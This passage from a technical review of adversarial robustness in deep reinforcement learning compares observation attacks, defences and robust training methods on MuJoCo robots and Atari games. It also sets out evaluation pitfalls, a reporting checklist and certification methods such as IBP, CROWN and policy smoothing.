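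The table gives the scores under PGD. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as its undefended, unattacked version.

| Agent | No defence | Moving average | 4-bit rounding | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
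| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Among undefended agents, SAC on Lunar Lander lost the most, with a score of 0.590. The same agent scored 0.967 under FGSM, a one-step attack, so a tester who had run only FGSM would have called it robust.

Several defences did more harm than the attacks. With outlier clipping, the Lunar Lander SAC agent scored about the same under all three attacks, between −0.846 and −0.862, so the clipping must have caused most of the damage. The detector replaces any reading that looks suspicious with an earlier one, which is dangerous if it mistakes a fast descent for an attack. Mohan and colleagues recommend the moving average, which raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. But it nearly halved the score of the highway SAC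 agent, which the attacks hadn't harmed. A tester should therefore always run a defence without an attack first.

Mohan and colleagues explain that the PPO agent scored above 1 because it was weak to begin with, so small perturbations sometimes improved its landings. These scores don't mean that attacks make an agent more robust. A weak agent also has a small clean return, and dividing by it exaggerates every change. If PPO's return under outlier clipping was about the same as SAC's, roughly −240, then PPO's clean return was only about 15, and a gain of 6 points would give a score of 1.4.

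The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in every test, including those with defences that ruined SAC. It probably takes the same actions whatever it observes. Such an agent is perfectly robust to false observations but may be useless as a driver, and only its clean return can show whether it is.

### 2,328 attackers for each agent

RoAd-RL's attacks need no training. The strongest attacks on walking robots do, and their strength depends on settings such as the learning rate. Earlier studies trained 30, 50 or 216 attackers and often didn't report which settings they had tried. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each agent, using three methods described earlier:

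| Attack | Settings | Attackers | CPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |

The hours come from a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which describes all 2,328 attackers as different settings. The search spaces in the original study give only 776 settings, so each evidently ran with three random seeds.

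The number of attackers matters because strong ones may be rare. If 2% of settings produce a catastrophic attacker, 30 settings chosen at random will miss all of them about 55% of the time, while 200 will miss them about 2% of the time. The minimum over 30 attackers is therefore not comparable with the minimum over 2,328.

A tester can't just reuse the settings that worked on another agent either. Andam and colleagues ran the 432 PA-AD settings against six agents, each with a different defence, and listed the strongest 5% for each, about 22 settings. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 22 with four settings in common have a similarity of $4/40=0.1$. The similarities were low, so a setting that defeats one defence often fails against another. Some of this may be chance, since an attacker's strength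 also varies with its random seed. Comparing lists from different seeds against the same agent would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The study also gives a real example of the problem with means. Among five agents that faced 432 PA-AD attackers, one never suffered a catastrophic drop. Yet another agent ranked first by both mean and median, even though some attackers made it fail completely.

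### Six training methods under test

The test subjects were PPO agents for three MuJoCo robots, each trained for 2 million steps with one of six robust methods:

- SA-Reg penalises the largest change in the action distribution that a perturbation within the budget can cause.
- Radial computes PPO's loss as if an attacker had made good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as the budget allows.
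- SA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL adversary.
- PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD adversary.
- WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst attack, and favours actions that this network rates highly.
- Advis, the researchers' own method, estimates the return under attack from ordinary training episodes.

Advis relies on importance sampling, which estimates how one policy would perform from episodes recorded under another. It multiplies each episode's return by

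$$\rho=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that recorded the episode and $\pi_{\text{wc}}$ is an approximation of the same policy under the worst attack. Episodes that the attacked policy would produce more often therefore count for more. The product can easily vanish: if each recorded action is 10% less likely under attack, $\rho$ is about 0.00003 after 100 steps. Advis deals with this by using short stretches of each episode and versions of the estimator that vary less. It needs no extra episodes and no extra network.

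The table gives the clean return and the lowest return over all attackers. The budgets are 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Method | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, attacked | Hopper, clean | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
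| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

WocaR-RL had the highest return without attacks on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the lowest return under attack on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, its return fell from 5,666 to −89, so anyone choosing an agent by its return without attacks would have picked the most fragile one.

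Advis had the highest attacked return on every robot. On HalfCheetah its lead over Radial was only 83 points, and retraining either agent with another seed might reverse it. Radial would easily beat Advis there if they were scored by adversarial regret, because Radial lost 26 points under attack and Advis lost 670.

On Walker2d the ranking depends on $\alpha$. Advis has the higher CVaR when $\alpha$ is 2% or less (the 47 strongest attackers or fewer), and SA-Reg does when $\alpha$ is larger. SA-Reg therefore has a few severe weaknesses but holds up better than Advis against the attackers just behind the strongest.

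The ranking also depends on the attack budget $\epsilon$, though less. Under the Robust Sarsa attack on the Hopper, Advis led SA-Reg by 640 points at $\epsilon=0.05$, 250 at 0.075 and 37 at 0.1. Advis, SA-Reg and Radial scored almost the same on the Hopper (996, 992 and 955) when A3C, another actor-critic algorithm, replaced PPO.

### How much the method's own authors decide

A method usually does well in its authors' own comparison, and several choices here favoured Advis. Andam and colleagues searched 135 combinations of settings for it, compared with at most 72 for SA-Reg. They also chose each method's final agent by its results against the same full set of attackers used for testing. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would against new attackers, and a method with more candidates gains more. The comparison also has no ordinary PPO agent, so it doesn't show how much any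 method improved on normal training.

The most important choice was to test each method alone. Earlier work usually combined WocaR-RL and the other methods with the SA-Reg penalty, but Andam and colleagues left the penalty out to isolate each method's contribution. The companion paper restored the penalty and tested the agents against attackers from the same search. The table gives the lowest returns under attack from both papers.

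| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |

With the penalty, WocaR-RL went from last place to a higher attacked return than Advis on two of the three robots. The result of −89 is therefore evidence about one part of WocaR-RL, and it would be unfair to judge the published method by it. Advis is the best of the six methods tested alone, but the same researchers have measured a better one.

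RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the companion paper's own methods, treat robustness as a constraint. During training, they raise the weight of the penalty whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds a set share of the clean return, and lower it otherwise. The companion paper doesn't include Advis, which still has the highest attacked return on the Hopper.

Li and colleagues measured a third worst-case value for WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah at the same budget. They trained 17 agents with the method's official code, which includes an SA-Reg-type penalty, and reported a median of 2,270. The three values for this method and budget are therefore −89, 2,270 and 4,397. Zhang and colleagues note that studies of defences for classifiers had already found that apparent robustness depends strongly on how it is tested.

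### Which attackers are worth the cost?

Testing the six agents took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or 1,382 for each agent. A machine with 64 processor cores would need more than five days per robot. These figures don't include the search for good training settings or the extra attacks that helped to choose the agents. Training an SA-Reg agent took only 2.2 hours.

PA-AD took about two thirds of the testing time but was the strongest attack on only one of the 18 agents, where it beat Robust Sarsa by 8 points. Without PA-AD, the study would have found practically the same worst cases in about a third of the time.

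That isn't a good reason to drop PA-AD in general. Li and colleagues attacked agents from five training methods on four robots, and PA-AD was the strongest attack on ten of the 20 agents, SA-RL on seven and Robust Sarsa on three, the reverse of the order that Andam and colleagues found. The two groups used different code and attacker settings, so it's impossible to tell which difference was responsible. A tester who can run only a few attackers should spread them over all three methods instead of searching one method thoroughly.

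Choosing attack settings by random search takes less computation than running the full grid. Andam and colleagues tried it for Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA agents, with 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the full grid, but the larger ones came close. The companion paper saved time by first running 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discarding the agents that did badly. Those agents were already known to be fragile, so only the remaining agents needed the full search.

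The attackers should also differ from those used to train the agent. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* found that agents trained against one adversary were robust only to that adversary's behaviour. Andam and colleagues' Hopper results fit this. The SA-ATLA agent kept a return of 1,452 against SA-RL, which it was trained against, but only 869 against Robust Sarsa. On HalfCheetah, the SA-ATLA agent didn't withstand even SA-RL.

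Most of this evidence concerns PPO, so the rankings above may not hold for SAC agents. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that several standard robust training methods exist only for algorithms like PPO, which learn from their newest episodes. It also notes that nobody had shown WocaR-RL working with algorithms like SAC on continuous actions.

### Seeds and averages

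Random seeds affect a test at three stages: when the victim trains, when a learned attacker trains, and when the tester runs the episodes. Using many seeds at one stage doesn't make up for using few at another. Andam and colleagues ran every attack for 1,000 episodes, 50 on each of 20 seeds, which measures one agent precisely but doesn't show whether the same method would produce an equally robust agent again. Li and colleagues provide better evidence on that question because they trained 17 agents per method, although a median doesn't show how bad the worst of the 17 were.

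Running few episodes can also bias the worst-case estimate. Suppose returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 600. The standard error of the mean is then about 85 with 50 episodes and 19 with 1,000. Even if all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their measured means would fall about 3.5 standard errors below the true mean, which is about 300 points with 50 episodes and 66 with 1,000. Running the strongest attacker again on new episodes and reporting that result corrects the bias and takes little compute.

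Andam and colleagues average episodes with the interquartile mean, which they take from Agarwal and colleagues (2021). It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. For returns of 10, 200, 290, 300, 300, 310, 310 and 320, the ordinary mean is 255 and the interquartile mean is 300.

Ignoring outliers is useful when a few lucky or unlucky runs would otherwise dominate, but in a robustness test the outliers may be the failures the tester is looking for. If an attack makes a robot fall immediately in 200 of 1,000 episodes and has no effect on the rest, the interquartile mean equals the clean return. The interquartile mean can also make an agent look too weak. SA-Reg's worst result on Walker2d is 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097, so some of those episodes must have scored far above 401. Reporting the share of episodes that end in a fall alongside either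 average avoids both problems.

### Does robustness cost clean performance?

In the six-method comparison, Advis paid for its robustness with a lower clean return, most clearly on the Hopper, where it had the lowest of the six. Li and colleagues studied this trade-off directly. They compared ordinary PPO with training that maximises the return under the strongest attacker:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;V^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

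where $V^{\pi\circ\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ when adversary $\nu$ alters its observations. The table gives the clean return followed by the lowest return under six attacks. BARPO is the researchers' own method.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
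| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training made every robot more robust but cut clean returns by 32% to 72%. On the Hopper, one of the weaker attacks raised the return of the agent trained this way from 2,101 to 3,156. An attack can hardly improve a good policy that much, so this agent had probably learned a poor one.

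Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off between robustness and performance without an attack comes from the training process, not the objective. In their theory, which assumes that perturbations never change which action is best, a single policy is optimal both with and without an attack. Training doesn't find it because the strongest attacker drives down the value of every fragile policy, and gradient methods can't cross these low-value regions to reach better policies. In a toy problem with two states, training from about a third of the starting policies ended in a poor solution. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* addresses a similar problem by limiting the attacks.

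The assumption suits a game with a few buttons better than a robot, because almost any change in a robot's joint angles slightly shifts the best torque. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a real conflict for continuous actions.

BARPO's experiments are more convincing than its theory. It replaces the strongest attacker with one that only maximises the KL divergence between the clean and disturbed policies, as MAD does, and mixes in ordinary training. Its clean returns are close to PPO's or above them, and its attacked returns are much higher than those of worst-case training. Even without the ordinary training, the weaker attacker raised clean returns by 75% to 156% over worst-case training and the lowest attacked returns by 4% to 209%, so much of the return lost in worst-case training was avoidable. But BARPO still loses some clean return on HalfCheetah and Ant, and under attack it loses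 between a third and two thirds of its return.

A stricter robustness target doesn't always make an agent more robust. In the companion paper by Andam and colleagues, RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah kept a return of 4,680 under the Robust Sarsa attack when training allowed an estimated loss of 20%, but only 888 when it allowed 10%. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) examines the same trade-off in networks that have some of their weights removed during training.

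When one agent has the higher return without attacks and another has the higher return under attack, the better choice depends on how often attacks happen. If an attack occurs in a share $p$ of episodes, the expected return is $(1-p)J(0)+pJ(\epsilon)$. On HalfCheetah, Advis has a higher expected return than WocaR-RL trained alone once $p$ exceeds about 17%. On Hopper, Advis overtakes SA-Reg only when $p$ is above 68%. These figures count a fall only as lost reward. If a fall would injure someone or destroy the robot, the return under attack should count for much more.

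### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge a robustness result, and repeat it, if the report includes the following:

- The clean return of the same agent in the same software version, along with the returns of an ordinary agent and a random one.
- The budget, its norm, the units of each feature, and whether the attack came before or after normalisation.
- Whether the agent used its mean action or sampled its actions, in both clean and attacked episodes.
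- The return at every budget, even if the main score is an area.
- The exact rule for success, if the report gives a success rate, and the action error as well as the lost return.
- Every attack method, the settings searched, the number of settings and seeds, and the computing time.
- The worst case and the CVaR at a stated $\alpha$, with the mean only as an addition.
- The strongest attacker's result on episodes that played no part in selecting it.
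- The number of independently trained victims, how the tester chose among them, and whether the same attackers served for selection and testing.
- The kind of average, and how many episodes ended in failure.
- The result of each defence without an attack, and against an attacker that knows about the defence.
- The return of every episode, as a file, so that others can compute a different score.

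## Proving a limit on what an attacker can do

An attack shows only that an agent's worst case is at least as bad as the return under that attack. A certificate proves that no attack within the budget, including one not yet invented, can push the agent's return below a given value or change its action by more than a given amount. The agent's true worst-case return lies between the return under the strongest known attack and the tightest certified lower bound. If the two are far apart, it remains unclear how fragile the agent is.

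### Enclosing every action at one step

The simplest certificates cover a single step and enclose all the actions the policy can output for observations within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by replacing every number in the network with a range and carrying the ranges forward layer by layer.

Take a policy with two observation components, two hidden units and one torque:

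$$h_1=\max(0,\,s_1+s_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,s_1-s_2),\qquad a=h_1-h_2$$

At $s=(0.5,\,0.4)$ the hidden units are 0.9 and 0.1, so the clean action is 0.8. With $\epsilon=0.1$, $s_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $s_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. IBP then gives:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1+s_2$ | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
| $s_1-s_2$ | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
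| $h_1$ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| $a$ | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 1.1 − 0 = 1.1 |

So no attacker with this budget can push the torque below 0.4 or above 1.1. This bound is correct but loose, because the real range is only 0.6 to 1.0. It becomes loose in the last row, where the value 0.4 combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $s_1=0.4$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $s_1=0.6$. One observation can't have both. IBP keeps only the range of each hidden unit and ignores that both units depend on the same inputs. In a deeper network this happens again at every layer.

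### Keeping the link to the input

Another method, CROWN, keeps that link by enclosing each hidden unit between two straight lines, which makes the bounds on the output linear functions of the observation.

In the example, $s_1+s_2$ is always positive, so $h_1$ is exactly $s_1+s_2$. The input to $h_2$, $z=s_1-s_2$, can have either sign. Between −0.1 and 0.3, $\max(0,z)$ lies above the line $z$ and below the line $0.75z+0.075$, which joins the two ends of the curve. Substituting these lines gives

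$$0.25\,s_1+1.75\,s_2-0.075\;\le\;a\;\le\;2\,s_2$$

The lower bound is smallest at $s=(0.4,\,0.3)$, where it equals 0.55, and the upper bound is at most 1.0, so CROWN's range is 0.55 to 1.0. This range is exact at the top and slightly too wide at the bottom, where the straight line lies above the bent curve.

Treating $z\ge0$ and $z<0$ as separate cases could remove the remaining error. But each hidden unit whose input can change sign doubles the number of cases, so 128 such units could require up to $2^{128}$ cases.

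Zhang and colleagues say that IBP takes about twice as much computation as running the network normally, and warn that its bounds are very loose. They combined IBP with a backward pass like CROWN's, which gave considerably tighter bounds and took about three times as long as a normal run in an efficient implementation. Policy networks for simulated robots are small, so the extra computation is manageable with either method.

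### One constant for the whole network

If the policy has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can't change any torque by more than $L\epsilon$. This limit is cruder, but it holds for every observation.

A simple way to bound $L$ is to add up the absolute weights going into each unit, take the largest sum in each layer, and multiply these sums. This works for common activation functions, such as tanh, whose slope never exceeds 1. In the example, both layers have a largest sum of 2, so $L\le4$ and the torque can change by at most 0.4. IBP gave the same limit, but the true maximum is 0.2.

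Some networks keep $L$ small by design, such as the Lipschitz policy networks that Nie and colleagues proposed in 2024 (cited by Andam and colleagues). Their certificate needs no extra computation during the test, but the agent can't react sharply to anything. With $L=1$, the observation must change by at least 2 units for a torque to go from −1 to 1, and a walking robot may need a sharper response when its foot touches the ground.

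### From one action to a whole episode

A limit on the action doesn't directly give a limit on the return. If an agent has discrete actions and no allowed perturbation changes its chosen action at any time step, the episode stays the same, and so does its return. Otherwise, the proof has to cover every sequence of actions the attacker could cause. Ten uncertain steps with two possible actions each already give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ episodes.

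This approach fails for continuous actions because torques almost always change slightly under attack. Zhang and colleagues could certify how much a torque might change, but not how much reward the agent would lose as a result. The loss depends on the robot's dynamics, which they considered too complex to bound except in the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pendulum.

Their theorem behind the MAD attack avoids the dynamics by allowing for the worst. With its constant corrected, it reads:

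$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. The correction comes from Andam and colleagues, who found in their 2026 paper on constrained training that the original proof had dropped a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. At $\gamma=0.99$ the correction raises the constant by only about 1%.

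### Why the theorem is weak over long horizons

The constant contains a square because the horizon enters it twice. Discounting makes the agent look ahead about $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If the distance is $\delta$, the attacker can change the agent's behaviour with probability about $\delta$ at each step, or about $\delta H$ times over the horizon. The theorem must also cover environments where a single change ruins everything that follows, reducing the return by up to $2R_{\max}H$. Multiplying the number of changes by this loss gives $2R_{\max}H^2\delta$.

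Two discounted returns differ by at most $2R_{\max}H$, so the theorem is informative only when $\delta$ is below $1/H$. The last column of the table converts this threshold into the largest shift in the mean of a single Gaussian torque.

| Discount factor γ | Steps ahead, H | Distance must be below | Shift in the mean must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 σ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.025 σ |
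| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0025 σ |

For a torque with $\sigma=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shift must stay below 0.0125. A Lipschitz policy would need $L$ below about 0.17 to guarantee this at the Hopper's usual budget of $\epsilon=0.075$. Moving that torque from −1 to 1 would then require some normalised reading to change by 12 standard deviations, so the robot could hardly walk.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for agents that always take their mean action, because the total variation distance between two different fixed actions is always 1. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the action at test time. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the mean action by a length $d$ gives a distance of roughly $0.4\,d/\sigma$. They print twice this value because they left out a factor of one half, but this overstates the distance, so the guarantee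 still holds. More noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the robot's movements less steady, and the guarantee covers only the noisy version of the agent.

Andam and colleagues also derived tighter forms of the bound. One replaces the maximum over states with an average over the states that the undisturbed agent visits, so a sensitive state it rarely reaches no longer determines the result. Another replaces $R_{\max}$ with the largest advantage, which is how much better or worse a single action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. If the largest advantage were a tenth of $R_{\max}$, the constant would shrink about tenfold. But this maximum covers every state, including those where a robot is about to fall and one torque may determine all its remaining reward.

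### Following the set of possible states

Reachability analysis uses the robot's dynamics instead of worst-case assumptions about them. It starts with the set of states the robot could be in, bounds the actions the policy could output there under attack, and computes a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets includes a state in which the robot has fallen, no attacker within the budget can make it fall during those steps.

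The sets can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Take the vehicle beside the drop again, with a policy that steers back by exactly the position it observes, and let an attacker falsify that position by up to 0.05. The true position cancels out at every step, so the vehicle never gets more than 0.05 from the centre. If the analysis stores only ranges, it misses this cancellation:

| Step | Range of observed position | Range of action | Range of next position |
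|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| 2 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 | ±0.15 |
| 3 | ±0.20 | ±0.20 | ±0.35 |
| 4 | ±0.40 | ±0.40 | ±0.75 |

After four steps, the analysis can't rule out a fall over the edge at −0.6, even though no attack can come close to causing one. An analysis that carries formulas forward, as CROWN does inside a network, would find the cancellation.

Walking robots are much harder to analyse. The proof needs a model of the dynamics with a guaranteed limit on its errors, which is hard to get because the forces on a foot change abruptly when it touches the ground. Rough learned models work well for planning attacks, which need only a useful direction, but they are not good enough for a proof that has to cover every case.

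### Adding noise to certify the return

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly, without a model of the robot or limits on its individual actions. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before its policy network processes it. The attacker has one ℓ2 budget for the whole episode,

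$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le\;B$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, and can save it for the moments that matter. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p=0.95$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the guaranteed success rate is 87% at $B=0.1$, 74% at $B=0.2$ and 36% at $B=0.4$. The idea is that a perturbation much smaller than the noise produces observations that the noise alone could easily have produced, so it can't change the outcome much more often than chance does.

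The same formula was already known for classifiers, but its proof doesn't carry over to an episode. With a single image, the attacker picks one perturbation before the noise is added, so the noisy inputs with and without the attack follow two Gaussians of the same shape, one of them shifted. In an episode, the attacker sees how the agent moved after the first noisy observation and can choose the second perturbation accordingly. For example, the attacker might add 0.2 if the first noise value pushed the agent left and subtract 0.2 if it pushed the agent right. The distribution of the second disturbance then has two peaks instead of one, so the comparison of two Gaussians of the same shape no longer applies.

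Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof in three steps:

1. They showed that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, since some deterministic attacker does at least as much harm.
2. They extended the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, to attackers who adapt. In the worst possible environment, the most harmful attacker spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.
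3. That leaves two one-dimensional Gaussians a distance $B$ apart, which gives the formula.

The guarantee is therefore just as strong against an attacker who adapts. But it holds only if the attacker doesn't know the current noise in advance, so it doesn't cover an intruder who can predict the agent's random number generator.

For tasks with more than two possible returns, the method plays many undisturbed episodes and applies the formula to the share of episodes above each possible return. It then combines the results into a limit on the mean return. Because the sample is finite, each share needs a margin of error, which is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence.

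### What smoothing can certify

Kumar and colleagues tested three tasks with discrete actions and one with continuous actions, a version of Mountain Car in which a DDPG agent controls the acceleration. The agent acts on its last five observations of position and velocity, and succeeds if the car reaches its goal within 999 steps. The attacker could alter each observation only when it first arrived, not later, when it was in the agent's memory.

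In Cartpole and in a single round of Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed mean return was higher than an ordinary agent's return under an actual attack. The paper doesn't claim this for Mountain Car, which has continuous actions, so the advantage is clear only for discrete actions.

The certificate also becomes weak when an episode consists of loosely connected parts. It gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The proof has to cover environments where one early perturbation affects all later rewards, whereas in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next one. Kumar and colleagues constructed an environment in which the attacker does exactly as much harm as the formula allows, so a better certificate would need assumptions about the task.

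The total budget makes the method hard to compare with the attacks on MuJoCo robots, which may change every reading by $\epsilon$ at every step. For the Hopper, 11 readings over 1,000 steps at $\epsilon=0.075$ amount to

$$B=0.075\times\sqrt{11\times1{,}000}\approx7.9$$

Even the modest guarantee of 74% above requires $\sigma=B$, which means adding noise of nearly eight standard deviations to every normalised reading. The robot would then get almost no information from its sensors. A smaller budget of $B=0.2$, spread evenly over the episode, allows a change of only 0.002 per reading. Policy smoothing therefore works better against an attacker who can interfere only briefly than against one who controls a sensor throughout the episode.

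### How far apart proofs and attacks are

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using four Atari agents they trained with certified bounds. For each agent, they counted the actions that no perturbation within 1/255 could change, then ran PGD attacks with 10 and 50 steps. The table gives the lower of the two returns under attack.

| Game | Share of actions with a certificate | Clean return | Return under PGD |
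|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

In Pong and Freeway, the certified results match the attack results, at least for the starting positions tested. In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions have no certificate, yet the PGD attack did not lower the agent's score. Another Pong agent, trained with PGD instead of certified bounds, also kept its full score of 21 under attack, although none of its actions had a certificate. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is fragile.

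For continuous actions, the closest equivalent is the "huge gap" that Andam and colleagues found between two estimates of the largest KL divergence between clean and disturbed actions. SGLD estimates it from below, and convex relaxation, the family of methods that includes CROWN, estimates it from above.

SGLD caused part of the gap by missing perturbations that power iteration found. The way Andam and colleagues calculate the upper limit also makes the gap look larger:

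$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{\max\big[(\underline\mu_i-\mu_i)^2,\;(\overline\mu_i-\mu_i)^2\big]}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\underline\mu_i$ and $\overline\mu_i$ are the proved limits on the mean of torque $i$. The formula squares each distance, so a limit that is twice too wide makes the squared distance four times too large. In the small network above, the best attack moves the torque by 0.2, while the CROWN limit is 0.25 and the IBP limit is 0.4. Squared, these are 0.04, 0.0625 and 0.16. The formula also uses the worst value for every torque, although a single false observation may not be able to produce them all at once.

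Kumar and colleagues attacked smoothed agents and found them much more robust than their certificates guaranteed. Here too, it was unclear whether the certificates understated the agents' robustness or the attack was too weak, since the added noise also makes a smoothed agent hard to attack.

Training an agent with a bound doesn't certify the trained agent either. Andam and colleagues trained a Hopper with a limit of 20% on the estimated loss under attack, but the strongest attacker cut its return from 2,276 to 1,074, a loss of 53%. To make training practical, they had dropped some terms of the bound and used the largest reward seen so far instead of the largest possible one. Training also penalises violations of the limit without ruling them out. A guarantee requires computing the full bound on the finished agent, and for a walking robot at the usual attack budgets, the theorem above would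 probably give a bound on the loss at least as large as the entire return.
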